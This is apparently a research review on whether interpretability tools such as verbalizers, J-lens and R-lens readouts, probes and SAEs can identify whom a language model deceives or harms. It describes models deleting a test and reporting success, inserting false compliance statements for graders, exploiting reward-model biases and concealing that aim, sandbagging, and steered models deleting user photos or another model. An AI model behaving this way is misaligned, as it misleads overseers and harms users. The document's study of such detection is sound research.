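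An activation from a conversation between a bank's assistant and a customer contains plenty of information about the customer. A verbalizer that detects deception could name the customer as the victim, and often be right, without extracting any plan from the activation. It would fail in less typical cases, such as when the assistant is loyal to the customer and deceives the bank.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested earlier verbalizers to see how much they depended on the activations. The questions were about simple facts, such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, a trained verbalizer answered 64% correctly on average, and the same language model given only the text also got 64%. With Ministral 8B, the verbalizer got 61% and the model given only the text got 68%.

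Li and colleagues then trained a model to rebuild the text from the activations. Llama answered 82% of the currency questions correctly from the rebuilt text, compared with 79% for the verbalizer. So a verbalizer's correct answers on such questions may show only that the activations preserve the text. When a verbalizer had learned facts that the model under study had not, it also gave made-up answers based on those facts.

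One reply is that an NLA's verbalizer has less to work with than a reader of the transcript, because it receives only a single activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this makes it less able to draw new inferences. The reply has some merit, but a single activation can still carry a lot of context, and the verbalizer's descriptions sometimes quote earlier sentences word for word. The researchers also acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests of how informative the descriptions are.

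Tests with secrets provide a stronger reply. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the original model and applied it to copies that had learned secrets afterwards. The oracles named the hidden word in only about a fifth of cases, but when they did, they must have obtained some information from the activations, because the word was not in the prompt and they could not have learned the secret during their own training.

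Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similar success with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden aim was to exploit supposed biases in reward models. AI agents investigating the model could identify this aim using an NLA, even without access to the training data. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the aim that connected them. But the NLA's verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so some of the information it gave could have come from its own weights.

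The researchers also tested whether a description reflected something the model was using. The user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the verbalizer's description, used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change to the activations, and ran the model again. It gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random change. This is evidence that the verbalizer was not purely guessing in one toy setting, though the model's behaviour was fragile and did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public service. The researchers did not edit the target of a plan.

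Better controls begin with texts whose contents the researchers know exactly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so researchers can tell which facts an activation at a given position could hold. If a description of that activation named a victim whom the story introduced only later, the name would have to be a guess.

### Reading the victim from the transcript

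Using the transcript avoids the verbalizer's confabulations because a reader can point to the line that supports each claim. The transcript also covers the parties' relationships over a whole task, which a single activation may not. In the case of the leaked answer, the model wrote that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". A reader can see from this line, without access to the activations, that the model was trying to appear innocent to whoever received the result.

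This method is much weaker when the model doesn't write down its plan. When Mythos Preview added the false statement of compliance, none of its written output discussed a grader. In Anthropic's automated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some awareness of being tested, and in most of those the model didn't express that awareness. Someone reading the transcript would see a simulated customer and an assistant, and might never consider that the model was directing its answer at an evaluator.

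The false statement of compliance had no function in the program, so its most likely purpose was to influence whoever or whatever inspected the script. A reader can infer this without seeing any of the model's reasoning, but can't easily tell whether the model had in mind an automated grader or a user who might skim the code. One of the verbalizer's descriptions narrows this down by referring to hiding intent from "code-checking heuristics".

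Verbalizers can also miss what the model writes openly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured awareness of testing in Claude Opus 4.6 by verbalizing 50 random tokens from each transcript. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed it in writing. On the blackmail test, however, the written responses showed awareness more often than the descriptions did. The sampled tokens usually didn't include any from the sentence in which the model mentioned the test, and even the descriptions of tokens next to that sentence showed no sign of awareness.

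An auditor could therefore use both sources, but they are not independent. After deleting the test, Mythos Preview reported success without mentioning the deletion, which from the transcript looks like deception of whoever reads the report. The verbalizer's output points to the grader. The report's reader and the grader may be the same party, since the episode took place during training. But an auditor who concluded from the system prompt that the report was for a grader would be relying on the same sentence that may have led the verbalizer to mention one.

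## Is the victim missing from the readout or from the model?

When a J-lens word list leaves out the victim of a plan, the model may have no record at that point of who does what to whom, or it may have one that the lens doesn't read. Dawlah and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart in three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last was trained to follow instructions. Their test sentences describe doctors, teachers and drivers rather than harmful plans.

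### The doctor and the lawyer

Dawlah and colleagues wrote the sentences in families of four. One person is the agent in two of the sentences and the patient in the other two, and the word order varies separately from the role. After each sentence, the model has to continue the text "Question: Who treated someone? Answer: The". The researchers compare the probabilities of the two possible answers as log-odds:

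ℓ = ln(P(doctor) / P(lawyer))

A positive value means that the model names the doctor as the person who gave the treatment.

| Sentence | Doctor's role | P(doctor) | P(lawyer) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | 0.994 | 0.0002 | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | 0.995 | 0.0002 | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | 0.267 | 0.726 | -1.00 |
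| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | 0.085 | 0.909 | -2.38 |

The sign matches the doctor's role every time, and word order changes only the size. Averaging over word order gives +8.56 when the doctor is the agent and -1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. The model is much less confident in the last two sentences, probably because doctors usually do the treating. Comparing sentences within a family removes this bias, but a monitor that reads one real plan has no matching sentence to compare it with.

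The main experiments paired doctor with nurse, teacher with student, and driver with passenger. They used four constructions: active and passive sentences, clefts ("it was the doctor who..."), relative clauses, and datives, in which one person gives something to the other. Each combination of pair and construction had 50 families, so each model processed 600 families, or 2,400 sentences.

### Reading the role from the activations

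Dawlah and colleagues took activations from about three-quarters of the way through each network and trained a linear probe to say whether the person in question was the agent or the patient. They gave the probe four versions of the same activation:

- the full residual stream;
- the J-space part, which an algorithm builds by choosing up to 16 J-lens directions that together best approximate the activation;
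- the remainder after subtracting the J-space part;
- the activation's projection onto a random subspace of the same rank as the J-space part.

The random subspace serves as a control because a probe limited to a few directions usually does worse than one with thousands, whatever those directions represent. The table shows accuracy at the last token of the sentence, and guessing would score 0.50.

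| Model | Full stream | Remainder | Random subspace | J-space part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.643 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.589 | 0.573 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.590 | 0.574 |

So the models do record the roles, and the probe can read them almost as well without the J-space part. The J-space part alone does worse than a random subspace. Tuning the probe did not eliminate this difference, and neither did using probes that could multiply their inputs together, as a tensor product would require. Over a wide range of settings, the best result for the J-space part was 0.645, while the random subspace reached 0.678 to 0.724.

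Which part of an activation counts as J-space depends partly on the researchers' choices. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that there are more J-lens directions than dimensions in the residual stream, so an activation can be broken down into them in more than one way. With enough directions, one could probably rebuild any activation, including its information about roles. The result therefore applies to the short lists of words that an auditor reads.

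It also doesn't settle whether the roles are missing from whatever the model uses to reason. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes the J-space as something researchers hope will approximate the model's real "cognitive space", but the two are not the same. A different lens might recover the roles. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) suggests designing a family of Jacobian lenses for different kinds of information, including information that isn't consistent across contexts. A person's role in one sentence could be this kind of information, but the paper analyzes only toy models.

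The top words in the J-lens lists included "sentence", "noun", "Passive" and "pronoun" on Gemma-3-27B-IT, and "verb" and "ambiguous" on Qwen3.6-27B. An auditor who saw "Passive" and could also see the word order might work out who treated whom. But these words suggest that the models treated the sentences as grammar exercises, and a model doing a real task may well have different content in its J-space.

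### People the probe has not seen before

A probe can score 0.98 on doctors and nurses without having learned anything general about the patient role. It could have learned separate patterns for "the doctor is the agent" and "the driver is the agent". A victim reader needs the general role, because it must identify people such as Omar and Dana, who were not in any training set.

Dawlah and colleagues checked this by training the probe on two of the pairs and testing it on the third. The table gives the results at the token that names the person.

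| Model | Full stream | Remainder | Random subspace | J-space part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.594 | 0.626 | 0.713 | 0.524 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.644 | 0.603 | 0.613 | 0.514 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.601 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.510 |

The full stream still gives higher accuracy than the J-space part, but the difference would not help an auditor much. If agent and patient are equally likely and the probe errs equally often in both directions, an accuracy of 0.98 provides about 0.86 of the one bit needed to tell them apart. An accuracy of 0.60 provides about 0.03 bits.

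At the end of the sentence, the probe did worse than guessing, scoring 0.283 on the full stream and 0.320 on the J-space part. Reversing all its answers on the full stream would make it right about 72% of the time, so the activations clearly contain some regularity. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way they set up the probe, since it affects every version of the activation. But an auditor could not know in advance which answers to reverse, and the probe did very well at this same position on familiar pairs.

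These tests may be too pessimistic. The probe learned from only two pairs of people, and four nouns are a thin basis for a general idea of a patient. In the Qwen row, a random subspace scored 0.713 and the full residual stream only 0.594, even though a projection of the stream can't hold more information than the stream itself. The probe must have picked up patterns in the full stream that were specific to its training pairs, so the 0.594 reflects the probe as much as the model. The evidence for a general "patient" direction is weak, but nobody has ruled one out.

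### Changing the answer without changing the roles

A model's answers about roles can differ from the internal representation it uses to assign them. Suppose an edit to the activations makes a model more likely to say "doctor", whatever the question. After reading "The lawyer treated the doctor", it might then answer that the doctor gave the treatment, even though the part of the network that assigns the roles still represents the lawyer as the agent.

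This matters for monitoring because a model that is ready to lie about whom it is deceiving will report a different victim from the one in its plan. A readout tied to the report could then identify the wrong victim.

To separate the two, Dawlah and colleagues looked for a direction, r, that distinguishes a person as agent from the same person as patient. They then pushed the activation at that person's token along the direction:

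h → h + s · c · r

Here c is the strength of the push and s is +1 (towards agent) or -1 (towards patient). All four sentences in a family get the same push.

In the doctor's family, a push towards doctor that only favours the word "doctor" raises the log-odds about equally in all four sentences, so the gap stays near 10.25. A push that makes the doctor the agent has little left to change in the two sentences where the doctor is already the agent, but it should raise the log-odds in the other two and so shrink the gap. A push towards patient should also shrink the gap, by lowering the log-odds where the doctor is the agent. The binding score is how much the gap shrinks, averaged over the two pushes.

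The pushes changed the models' answers, at least on the two Gemma models. On Gemma-3-12B, a push towards agent moved the log-odds by +0.94 and a push towards patient by -0.99, while a random direction of the same length moved them by only -0.01. The binding score behaved differently. The table shows three strengths of push on Gemma-3-27B-IT, and its last column uses the direction for somebody who isn't in the sentence, such as a chef.

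| Strength of the push | Change in the answer (log-odds) | Binding score | Binding score for an absent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.328 | -0.013 | -0.016 |
| 128 | 0.645 | -0.057 | -0.056 |
| 256 | 1.255 | -0.181 | -0.216 |

The scores are slightly negative, so the gap widened if anything, and the chef's direction had about as much effect as the doctor's. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-3-12B also showed no effect on binding beyond that of the control. On Qwen, the pushes didn't even shift the answer the intended way.

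Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the directions affect what the model reports but not how it assigns the roles. I would put less weight on the claim about role assignment than on the decoding results, because a check on the editing method failed. They tried to turn the doctor into a nurse by swapping the strengths of the J-lens directions for the two words and leaving the rest of the activation alone. This should have raised the probability of the other word by at least 0.05, but the actual changes were between 0.0001 and 0.0048. An editing method that can't change a person's occupation may also be too weak to change what they did, and Dawlah and colleagues accept that this could also explain their result.

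This result is also hard to treat as a finding about the J-space, because the formulas for the direction use the whole activation, not just its J-space part. The experiment shows that a direction in the residual stream can change the model's report, but it doesn't show how much of that direction the J-lens reads.

Stronger edits are possible. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags that link people to countries, nearly all of the model's answers changed. Dawlah and colleagues suggest remedying their own test in a similar way, by copying in the activation from the sentence with the roles reversed and using its effect to calibrate the push.

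### Removing the J-space

The third experiment tested whether a model can still assign roles without its J-space. For each sentence, Dawlah and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens directions and set the activation's component along them to zero. As a control, they did the same with ten random directions.

Damaging a network can make it worse at everything, so the models also had a recall task, which asks which of the two people matches a professional cue. The measure of interest is the damage to roles over and above the damage to recall:

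deficit = (share of the role margin lost) − (share of the recall margin lost)

The margin is the average log-odds in favour of the correct answer. The table shows the results of removing the directions at the token that names the person.

| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Deficit, J-space removed | Deficit, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | -0.009 |
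| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

Dawlah and colleagues count only Gemma-3-27B-IT as a case of damage to binding. In that model, recall accuracy stayed at 0.920 and the random edit had almost no effect. The same removal had no noticeable effect on any of the models when applied at the end of the sentence.

Gemma-3-12B lost a similar share of its role margin, but its recall also got worse and the random edit did some harm, so the control failed. Dawlah and colleagues report this as no binding-specific damage, which seems too strong; "unresolved" would be fairer. They also argue that the positive result on Gemma-3-27B-IT proves the test works, so the other two results are real absences, but a test that is sensitive enough for one model may not be for another.

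Removing the J-space hurts a model's grasp of roles, even though a probe can't find the roles there. These results are compatible because the J-space may contain other information the model needs to assign roles. For instance, its directions might help the model keep track of which person it is dealing with. But if that were their only function, removing them should have reduced recall on Gemma-3-27B-IT more than it did.

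Gemma-3-27B-IT differs from Gemma-3-12B in both size and instruction training, so the experiment can't show which one explains the exception. If it is the instruction training, the exception matters more than the general pattern, because nearly all the models that auditors want to monitor are trained to follow instructions.

### The same result with the R-lens

The damage on Gemma-3-27B-IT appeared under three versions of the lens, with deficits of 0.275, 0.299 and 0.280. One was the R-lens, which *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) presents as a replacement for the J-lens. The R-lens uses the same averaging as the J-lens but traces effects backwards through the network differently. It treats some quantities, such as the scaling factor in the normalisation steps, as constants, so that fewer errors build up from layer to layer. This doesn't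 change the model's outputs.

The R-lens helps mainly in the early layers, where J-lens lists are often gibberish. In a sentence about the athlete Michael Jordan, the R-lens listed "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens only at layer 20. Dawlah and colleagues write in their survey of earlier work that the R-lens indexes its directions by relation, but the post by Blank, Bhatia and Nanda describes no such indexing. Like the J-lens, the R-lens produces a ranked list of words that doesn't mark which is the agent and which is the patient.

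The agreement between the three lenses is still useful. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the page that distributes the files, the R-lens and its matching J-lens were fitted on only 25 prompts, while the J-lenses that Dawlah and colleagues used on the other two models were fitted on 1,000. The finding on Gemma-3-27B-IT evidently doesn't depend on one way of fitting a lens. But it comes from only one model, and at three-quarters depth the R-lens can add less than it would in earlier layers.

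### Similar tests on other tools

Nobody appears to have replicated these experiments or published a reply to them. A few related tests exist, but none uses the same sentences.

The closest work using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is Zhang and McCoy's *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026). They gave three open language models sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", with 77 possible occupations, and trained SAEs on the activations at the full stop. Without labels, the SAEs learned features for a word in a particular position, such as "actor as subject". When one sentence had the word in that position and another didn't, the feature was more active on the first about 94 to 98% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

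It is less clear whether the dictionaries auditors use contain such features. These SAEs were trained only on short sentences of a single type, which are much easier to cover than general text. The sentences were also all active, so the subject always came first and was always the actor. A feature for "actor as subject" may therefore be a feature for "actor as the first noun", a possibility Dawlah and colleagues varied the word order to rule out.

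Zhang and McCoy's explanation of their results might also explain the poor performance on new pairs of people. They found that a tensor product of words and positions approximates the activations fairly well. In a tensor product, the difference between "doctor as agent" and "doctor as patient" points in a different direction from the difference between "driver as agent" and "driver as patient", so there would be little reason to expect a linear probe that has learned the first to succeed on the second. A readout that had a vector for each word and each role could combine them as needed, and in an exploratory test, Zhang and McCoy's approximation did extend to combinations left out of its training. However, every word in those combinations had appeared in the training data in some other role, and a stranger's name would not have.

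An older study, *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025), gives more reason for pessimism. It examined BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, which are all small or old by now. In all four, the activation for "the lawyer saved the author" was more similar to the one for "the author saved the lawyer" than to the one for "the author was saved by the lawyer". People who rated the same pairs gave more weight to meaning than to grammar.

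In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for role information anywhere in the activations, using 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, and found little. Their test was harder than the one behind Dawlah and colleagues' 0.98, so the two results need not conflict. The classifier received the difference between two activations and had to determine whether the two sentences had the same roles, in constructions absent from its training data. If a model marks the roles as +1 or -1 along a single direction, sentences with the same roles differ by 0, and sentences with opposite roles differ by +2 or -2. No single cut-off separates 0 from both +2 and -2, so even with perfect information a linear classifier would get at most three-quarters of a balanced set right.

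Some of BERT's attention heads, which set how much each word draws on every other word, did capture the roles regardless of sentence construction. This fits the second view, that the victim can be found in the links between tokens.

Verbalizers have had no comparable test. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) comes closest, using word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". It combined the activations of three words and checked whether the description of the result contained the fourth. The descriptions treated the first and second words differently, though the two were closely related, which suggests that the verbalizer responds to how a concept enters the calculation and not only to its presence. The results depended heavily on position. On Llama-3.3-70B, 87% of descriptions at the final line break mentioned the target word, but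 at another position no model's descriptions mentioned any of the words. Because an analogy has no agent or patient, these results do not show that a verbalizer would assign the doctor and the lawyer to the correct roles.

### How far this supports each view

The sceptics are right about the J-lens, at least for sentences like these. An auditor who has only its word list can't recover the roles, even though the model represents them. But this isn't true of every list of features, given what Zhang and McCoy's SAEs learned.

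The accuracy of 0.975 to 0.989 on the full stream supports the view that a suitable probe could read the victim, but only for people the probe has already been trained on. That could be good enough for "user" and "grader", which appear in many transcripts, but not for a bank clerk who appears once.

The proposal to have a verbal description name the victim has indirect support. A verbalizer receives the whole activation, including the remainder that the J-lens discards, so the information is available to it, but whether it would use that information is unknown. Dawlah and colleagues suggest testing this by running natural language autoencoders on Gemma-3-27B-IT.

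The examples tested here are quite unlike harmful plans. The lawyer in "The doctor treated the lawyer" presumably benefits, and a probe for grammatical patients would not distinguish people who benefit from people who are harmed. None of the 600 families includes the model itself, a user or an overseer, so the results can't show whether a model tracks its own role in a deception as it tracks a doctor's role in a treatment.

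## Do signals of harm and deception change with the victim?

The sentences about doctors and lawyers contain no harm, so they can't show whether a harm signal differs with the victim. If a model had one pattern for deceiving a user and another for deceiving a grader, an auditor could identify the deceived party from the active pattern, without decoding who does what to whom. A flat readout might then be enough, contrary to the first view. If there is only one general pattern for deception, the auditor needs a probe for roles or a description in words.

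An activation can also contain both kinds of signal. Suppose three numbers represent deception in general, deception of a user and deception of an evaluator:

- lying to a user = (1, 1, 0)
- lying to an evaluator = (1, 0, 1)
- answering honestly = (0, 0, 0)

A probe that reads only the first number detects both lies but doesn't distinguish them. A probe that subtracts the third number from the second gives +1 for the lie to the user and -1 for the lie to the evaluator. So if a probe trained on lies to users also detects lies to evaluators, the two kinds of lie have something in common, but they may also differ in a way that the probe doesn't measure. To find such a difference, researchers have to change only the victim and keep the harm the same, but most experiments change other things as well.

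### Harm aimed at the model

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their notion of pain includes grief, humiliation and repeated failure, and they leave open whether a model can feel any of it. They took 100 sentences about painful situations and 100 about situations that resemble them without being painful, such as a threat that comes to nothing, and subtracted the average activations:

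v = mean(pain sentences) − mean(control sentences)

They then removed the parts of v that varied a lot among the control sentences, and measured how far 420 short conversations projected onto the remaining vector. In 220 conversations, the user mistreated the model, for instance by insulting it or threatening to shut it down. In another 100, the user described their own suffering, and the last 100 were neutral. The table gives the average scores for this vector and for two comparison directions that Tagliabue and colleagues built in a similar way, in standard deviations from the mean of all the conversations.

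| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| User describes their own suffering | -0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Neutral | -0.35 | -0.74 | -0.79 |

Fear and negative emotion scores are high whoever is suffering, while pain scores are high only when the model is the target. An auditor could use fear to find conversations in which something is wrong, and pain to judge whether it is happening to the model or the user. This would be a flat readout that identifies a target, at least on average. Scores for individual kinds of harm vary more. For example, threats to shut the model down scored +0.70 on fear but only +0.23 on pain.

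The two groups of conversations also differ in the kind of harm. The model faces mainly insults, rejection and pressure, while the users describe illness, grief and abuse. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore rewrote 60 of the hostile conversations so that the user aimed the same words at themselves, for example by changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". This lowered the pain score by 0.39 to 0.51, depending on the type of hostility, which was about half of its rise above the neutral conversations. The fear score fell by only about 0.2. So a good part of the pain signal depends on the target, but much of it appears with hostile words regardless of the target.

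The part of the signal that depends on the target may not be specific to the model. In another test, the assistant spoke every line and the researchers measured the activation just before the user's reply. Harm to the user then scored +0.46 and the assistant's suffering -0.52, almost the same as before the roles were swapped. Telling the model that the listener was a nurse or a talking teapot made little difference. These results fit a signal for harm to whoever speaks next, although Tagliabue and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models took on the identities they were given. Bogdan and Lindsey's slots for personality traits also depended on which character was current, and none was reserved for the user or the model.

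In an ordinary chat, the model is the next speaker, so a signal for "the next speaker" and a signal for "the model" would lead an auditor to the same answer. They could lead to different answers when a model writes dialogue for other people or simulates a user. Presenting each conversation as lines from a book that the user was writing shrank the gap between harm and suffering to 22% of its previous size in the typical model. An auditor could therefore still see a weak sign of harm to the model in a story that has nothing to do with the model.

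### The same insults with three targets

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) placed the same 20 insults and threats in three settings. In the first, they were aimed at the assistant. In the second, somebody was planning to say them to a coworker, and in the third, the user's partner had already said them to the user. Each setting also had 20 neutral requests. Ferrara measured how much further the insults and threats projected onto the pain direction than these requests did, to cancel out the effect of the words describing the setting.

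At a late layer, insults aimed at the assistant projected 4.1 to 9.7 standard deviations further along the pain direction than neutral requests did in the three models tested. But the same insults projected even further when aimed at the coworker or the user, which is the opposite of what the first study would suggest. Tagliabue told Ferrara that his team had compared the targets in middle layers, so Ferrara rebuilt the pain direction at every layer and repeated the measurement.

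| Model | Layers where harm to the assistant was clearly highest | Late layer: assistant minus coworker | Late layer: assistant minus user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 of 32 | -4.1 | -2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 of 28 | -15.1 | -6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15 of 64 | -0.9 | -2.5 |

The layers where harm to the assistant projected furthest are mostly early ones. In Qwen2.5-32B, 11 of these 15 layers are between layers 8 and 19. From the middle of each network onwards, harm to the coworker or the user projected further than harm to the assistant in most layers, and it did so at the last layer in all three models. At the middle layers Tagliabue had named, harm to the assistant projected furthest in Qwen2.5-7B and tied with harm to the coworker in the other two models.

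An auditor who guessed the target from the strength of the signal could get different answers at different layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the assistant scores 5.85 at layer 8, compared with 4.50 for the coworker and 4.64 for the user. At layer 24, the coworker scores about 15 standard deviations higher than the assistant. It is unclear which layer to rely on, because nobody has established what the model uses the signal for at either layer.

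The experiment is also small, with only one setting for each target, and the settings differ in more than who is insulted. For instance, the insult to the coworker hasn't happened yet, while the user's partner has already spoken. The neutral requests can't correct for this, so some of the difference between the coworker and the assistant might arise because the model could still prevent the insult to the coworker.

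### Whose pain is it?

Ferrara was also testing a claim that came with a public release of a modified Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, from which the developer had removed the pain direction. According to Ferrara, the developer argued that the direction marks pain only as a topic. As evidence, the developer reported that directions built from first-person and third-person sentences are nearly the same, and that insults aimed at the model do not activate the pain direction.

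The insults did register in Ferrara's three models, and the directions for "my pain" and "her pain" overlapped only partly. Their cosine similarity was 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Squaring the cosine similarity gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, here 40 to 53%. So roughly half of what separates "my pain" from the control sentences also separates "her pain" from them.

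The shared half is enough for a detector to work on both first-person and third-person pain. The first-person direction separated third-person pain sentences from controls with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.97. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. First-person pain projected about twice as far along this direction as third-person pain, and the direction separated the two with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86. Pronouns explain only part of this difference, because the same direction separated first-person from third-person control sentences with an AUC of just 0.58 to 0.63.

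Ferrara concludes that the direction tracks more than topic, which seems right for these models. The release could still be correct about Qwen3.5-4B, which Ferrara did not test.

When a message mentions self-harm, it matters who is at risk, because a user in danger needs help themselves, while a user describing a friend's crisis may need advice on how to help. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) trained linear probes on the activations of four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to detect self-harm posts from social media. The best probe for each model had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.82 on a set of 400 posts and 0.92 to 0.97 on a set of 600 posts with cleaner labels.

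On the harder set, the false positives were mostly mental health advocacy posts, posts with content warnings, and third-person descriptions of a crisis. These posts use the vocabulary of self-harm, but their writers aren't expressing their own distress. The probe had partly learned to detect the topic of self-harm rather than a person at risk.

The models may still have represented whose crisis it was. The control posts in that set contained no sensitive content, so a probe could do well in training by detecting the topic, and there was little pressure for it to learn anything about the person. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also don't report how many of the errors were third-person descriptions. Their results do agree with Ferrara's that depth matters. The average self-harm direction in the first third of a network had a cosine of only 0.14 to 0.38 with the one in the last third, so a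 direction that worked at one depth could fail at another.

### When the model does the harm

In all these texts, somebody other than the model does the harm, or nobody does. The closest evidence about harm by the model comes from steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models to stop denying that they have feelings, then steered them along the pain direction and asked them to choose between two buttons, one of which had a harmful effect.

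Ferrara repeated part of the experiment with and without the fine-tuning. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B without the fine-tuning chose the harmful button when the other button turned on a desk lamp.

| Effect of the harmful button | No steering | Pain direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the user's photos | 0% | 80% | 23% |
| Deletes the model's own weights | 6% | 89% | 36% |

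In the original experiment, where the alternative was to do nothing, steering the fine-tuned 32B model also made it choose to delete another model in 54% of trials, up from less than 1%. Steering with a random direction raised this to 27%. So adding a direction that is sensitive to harm against the model made the model more likely to harm the user, another model and itself. If the direction were active before a harmful act, an auditor would learn very little from it about who would be harmed.

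The model may not have been targeting anyone. In another version of the task, the harmful button was described as relieving pain. With the pain direction added, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the user's photos in 92% of trials when that button was described first, but in only 16% when it was described second. It never deleted them without steering. Much of the effect is therefore a tendency to pick the first option. Tagliabue and colleagues also interpret their results more as a disruption of the model's usual avoidance of harm than as an attempt to escape pain.

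Asking the model about the signal doesn't help either. Ferrara injected pain, sadness and other directions while models did neutral tasks, then asked what had changed. As the models began their reports, a probe could tell injected pain from injected sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy. Yet when the injection continued during the question, at about the strength used in the original study, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. These states were artificial, and a model might more often report one that arose naturally. But an auditor who relies on the model's account could miss even a strong signal of harm to the model.

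### Concealment from an overseer

The evidence is thinner and less direct when the victim is the overseer. Some of it comes from a post on the forum LessWrong by Hoffend, an independent researcher, which has not been peer reviewed. *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had deliberately given a fault. The model was first trained on documents about supposed biases in reward models, then trained to exploit those biases, and finally trained to resist questions about what it was doing.

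Hoffend had previously compared 3,573 pairs of answers, one concealing the model's aim and the other admitting it, and found 43 SAE features that were reliably more active during concealment. The follow-up traces some of these features through training, and the table shows two of them. Each number is the feature's average activation during concealment minus its average during confession.

| Feature, as Hoffend describes it | After reading about the biases | After learning to exploit them | After learning to resist questions |
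|---|---|---|---|
| Deflecting with praise or validation | -0.0002 | -0.0046 | +0.0398 |
| Deflecting with a stock self-description | 0.0000 | +0.0001 | +0.0122 |

This model misbehaves toward two parties by exploiting the reward model and deceiving anyone who asks about its aims. The deflection features appeared only after the last training stage, which concerned the questioner, as one would expect if the two kinds of misbehaviour had separate signals. A simpler explanation is that this stage taught the model certain polite phrases, and the features detect those phrases.

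The design also rules out any direct effect of the questioner's identity. Hoffend passed only the text of each answer through the model, without the conversation that led to it, so the activations could not show whether a user, an evaluator or a developer had asked unless the answer itself gave a clue. The 43 features could therefore be signals of concealment from anyone, and this method would not reveal whether they respond more strongly to concealment from one party.

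Hoffend's second experiment varied the overseer, but it measured the model's behaviour, not its features. In the prompts, Hoffend told the model that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred a certain kind of answer, such as one with bullet points or historical figures. Of the 750 answers for each group, 80.0%, 80.0% and 78.4% respectively matched the preference, and the differences were not statistically significant. Hoffend estimates that the experiment could have detected a difference of about four to five percentage points.

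This is very weak evidence that the model treats all overseers alike. Every condition stated a preference, so it is unclear how many answers would have matched without one. The automatic checks were also lenient. An answer counted as using bullet points if it had more than three line breaks, and as mentioning a historical figure if it contained the digits "18" anywhere. A rate of exactly 80% would result if four of the five checks always passed and the fifth never did, though other combinations would also produce it.

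Even a better version of the experiment would have tested instruction-following, which involves no concealment. Hoffend acknowledges that the model might represent reward models in a special way that it would miss, and suggests checking whether the concealment features change when the text mentions different evaluators.

### Lies to different parties

Detectors that work on lies in very different situations are the best evidence for a general signal of deception. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), introduced one that later researchers have often used as a baseline. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works:

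1. A model is given an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person "making statements about the world".
2. Researchers insert the same reply after both instructions, such as "The blue whale is the…", and record the activations.
3. They leave out the last few tokens, so that the probe can't simply learn whether the finished statement is true.
4. They train a linear probe to tell which instruction the model had received.

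The reply is the same in both cases, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe achieved an AUC above 0.96 on tests that included concealing insider trading and sandbagging on safety evaluations. A sandbagging model deceives an evaluator, while a model that conceals insider trading presumably deceives an employer or a regulator.

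This transfer suggests that lies to different parties share a signal, like the first number in the three-number example. It isn't evidence that the model represents those lies identically. The training instructions don't specify a listener, so the probe couldn't learn a difference between lying to an evaluator and lying to an employer, even if the activations contain one.

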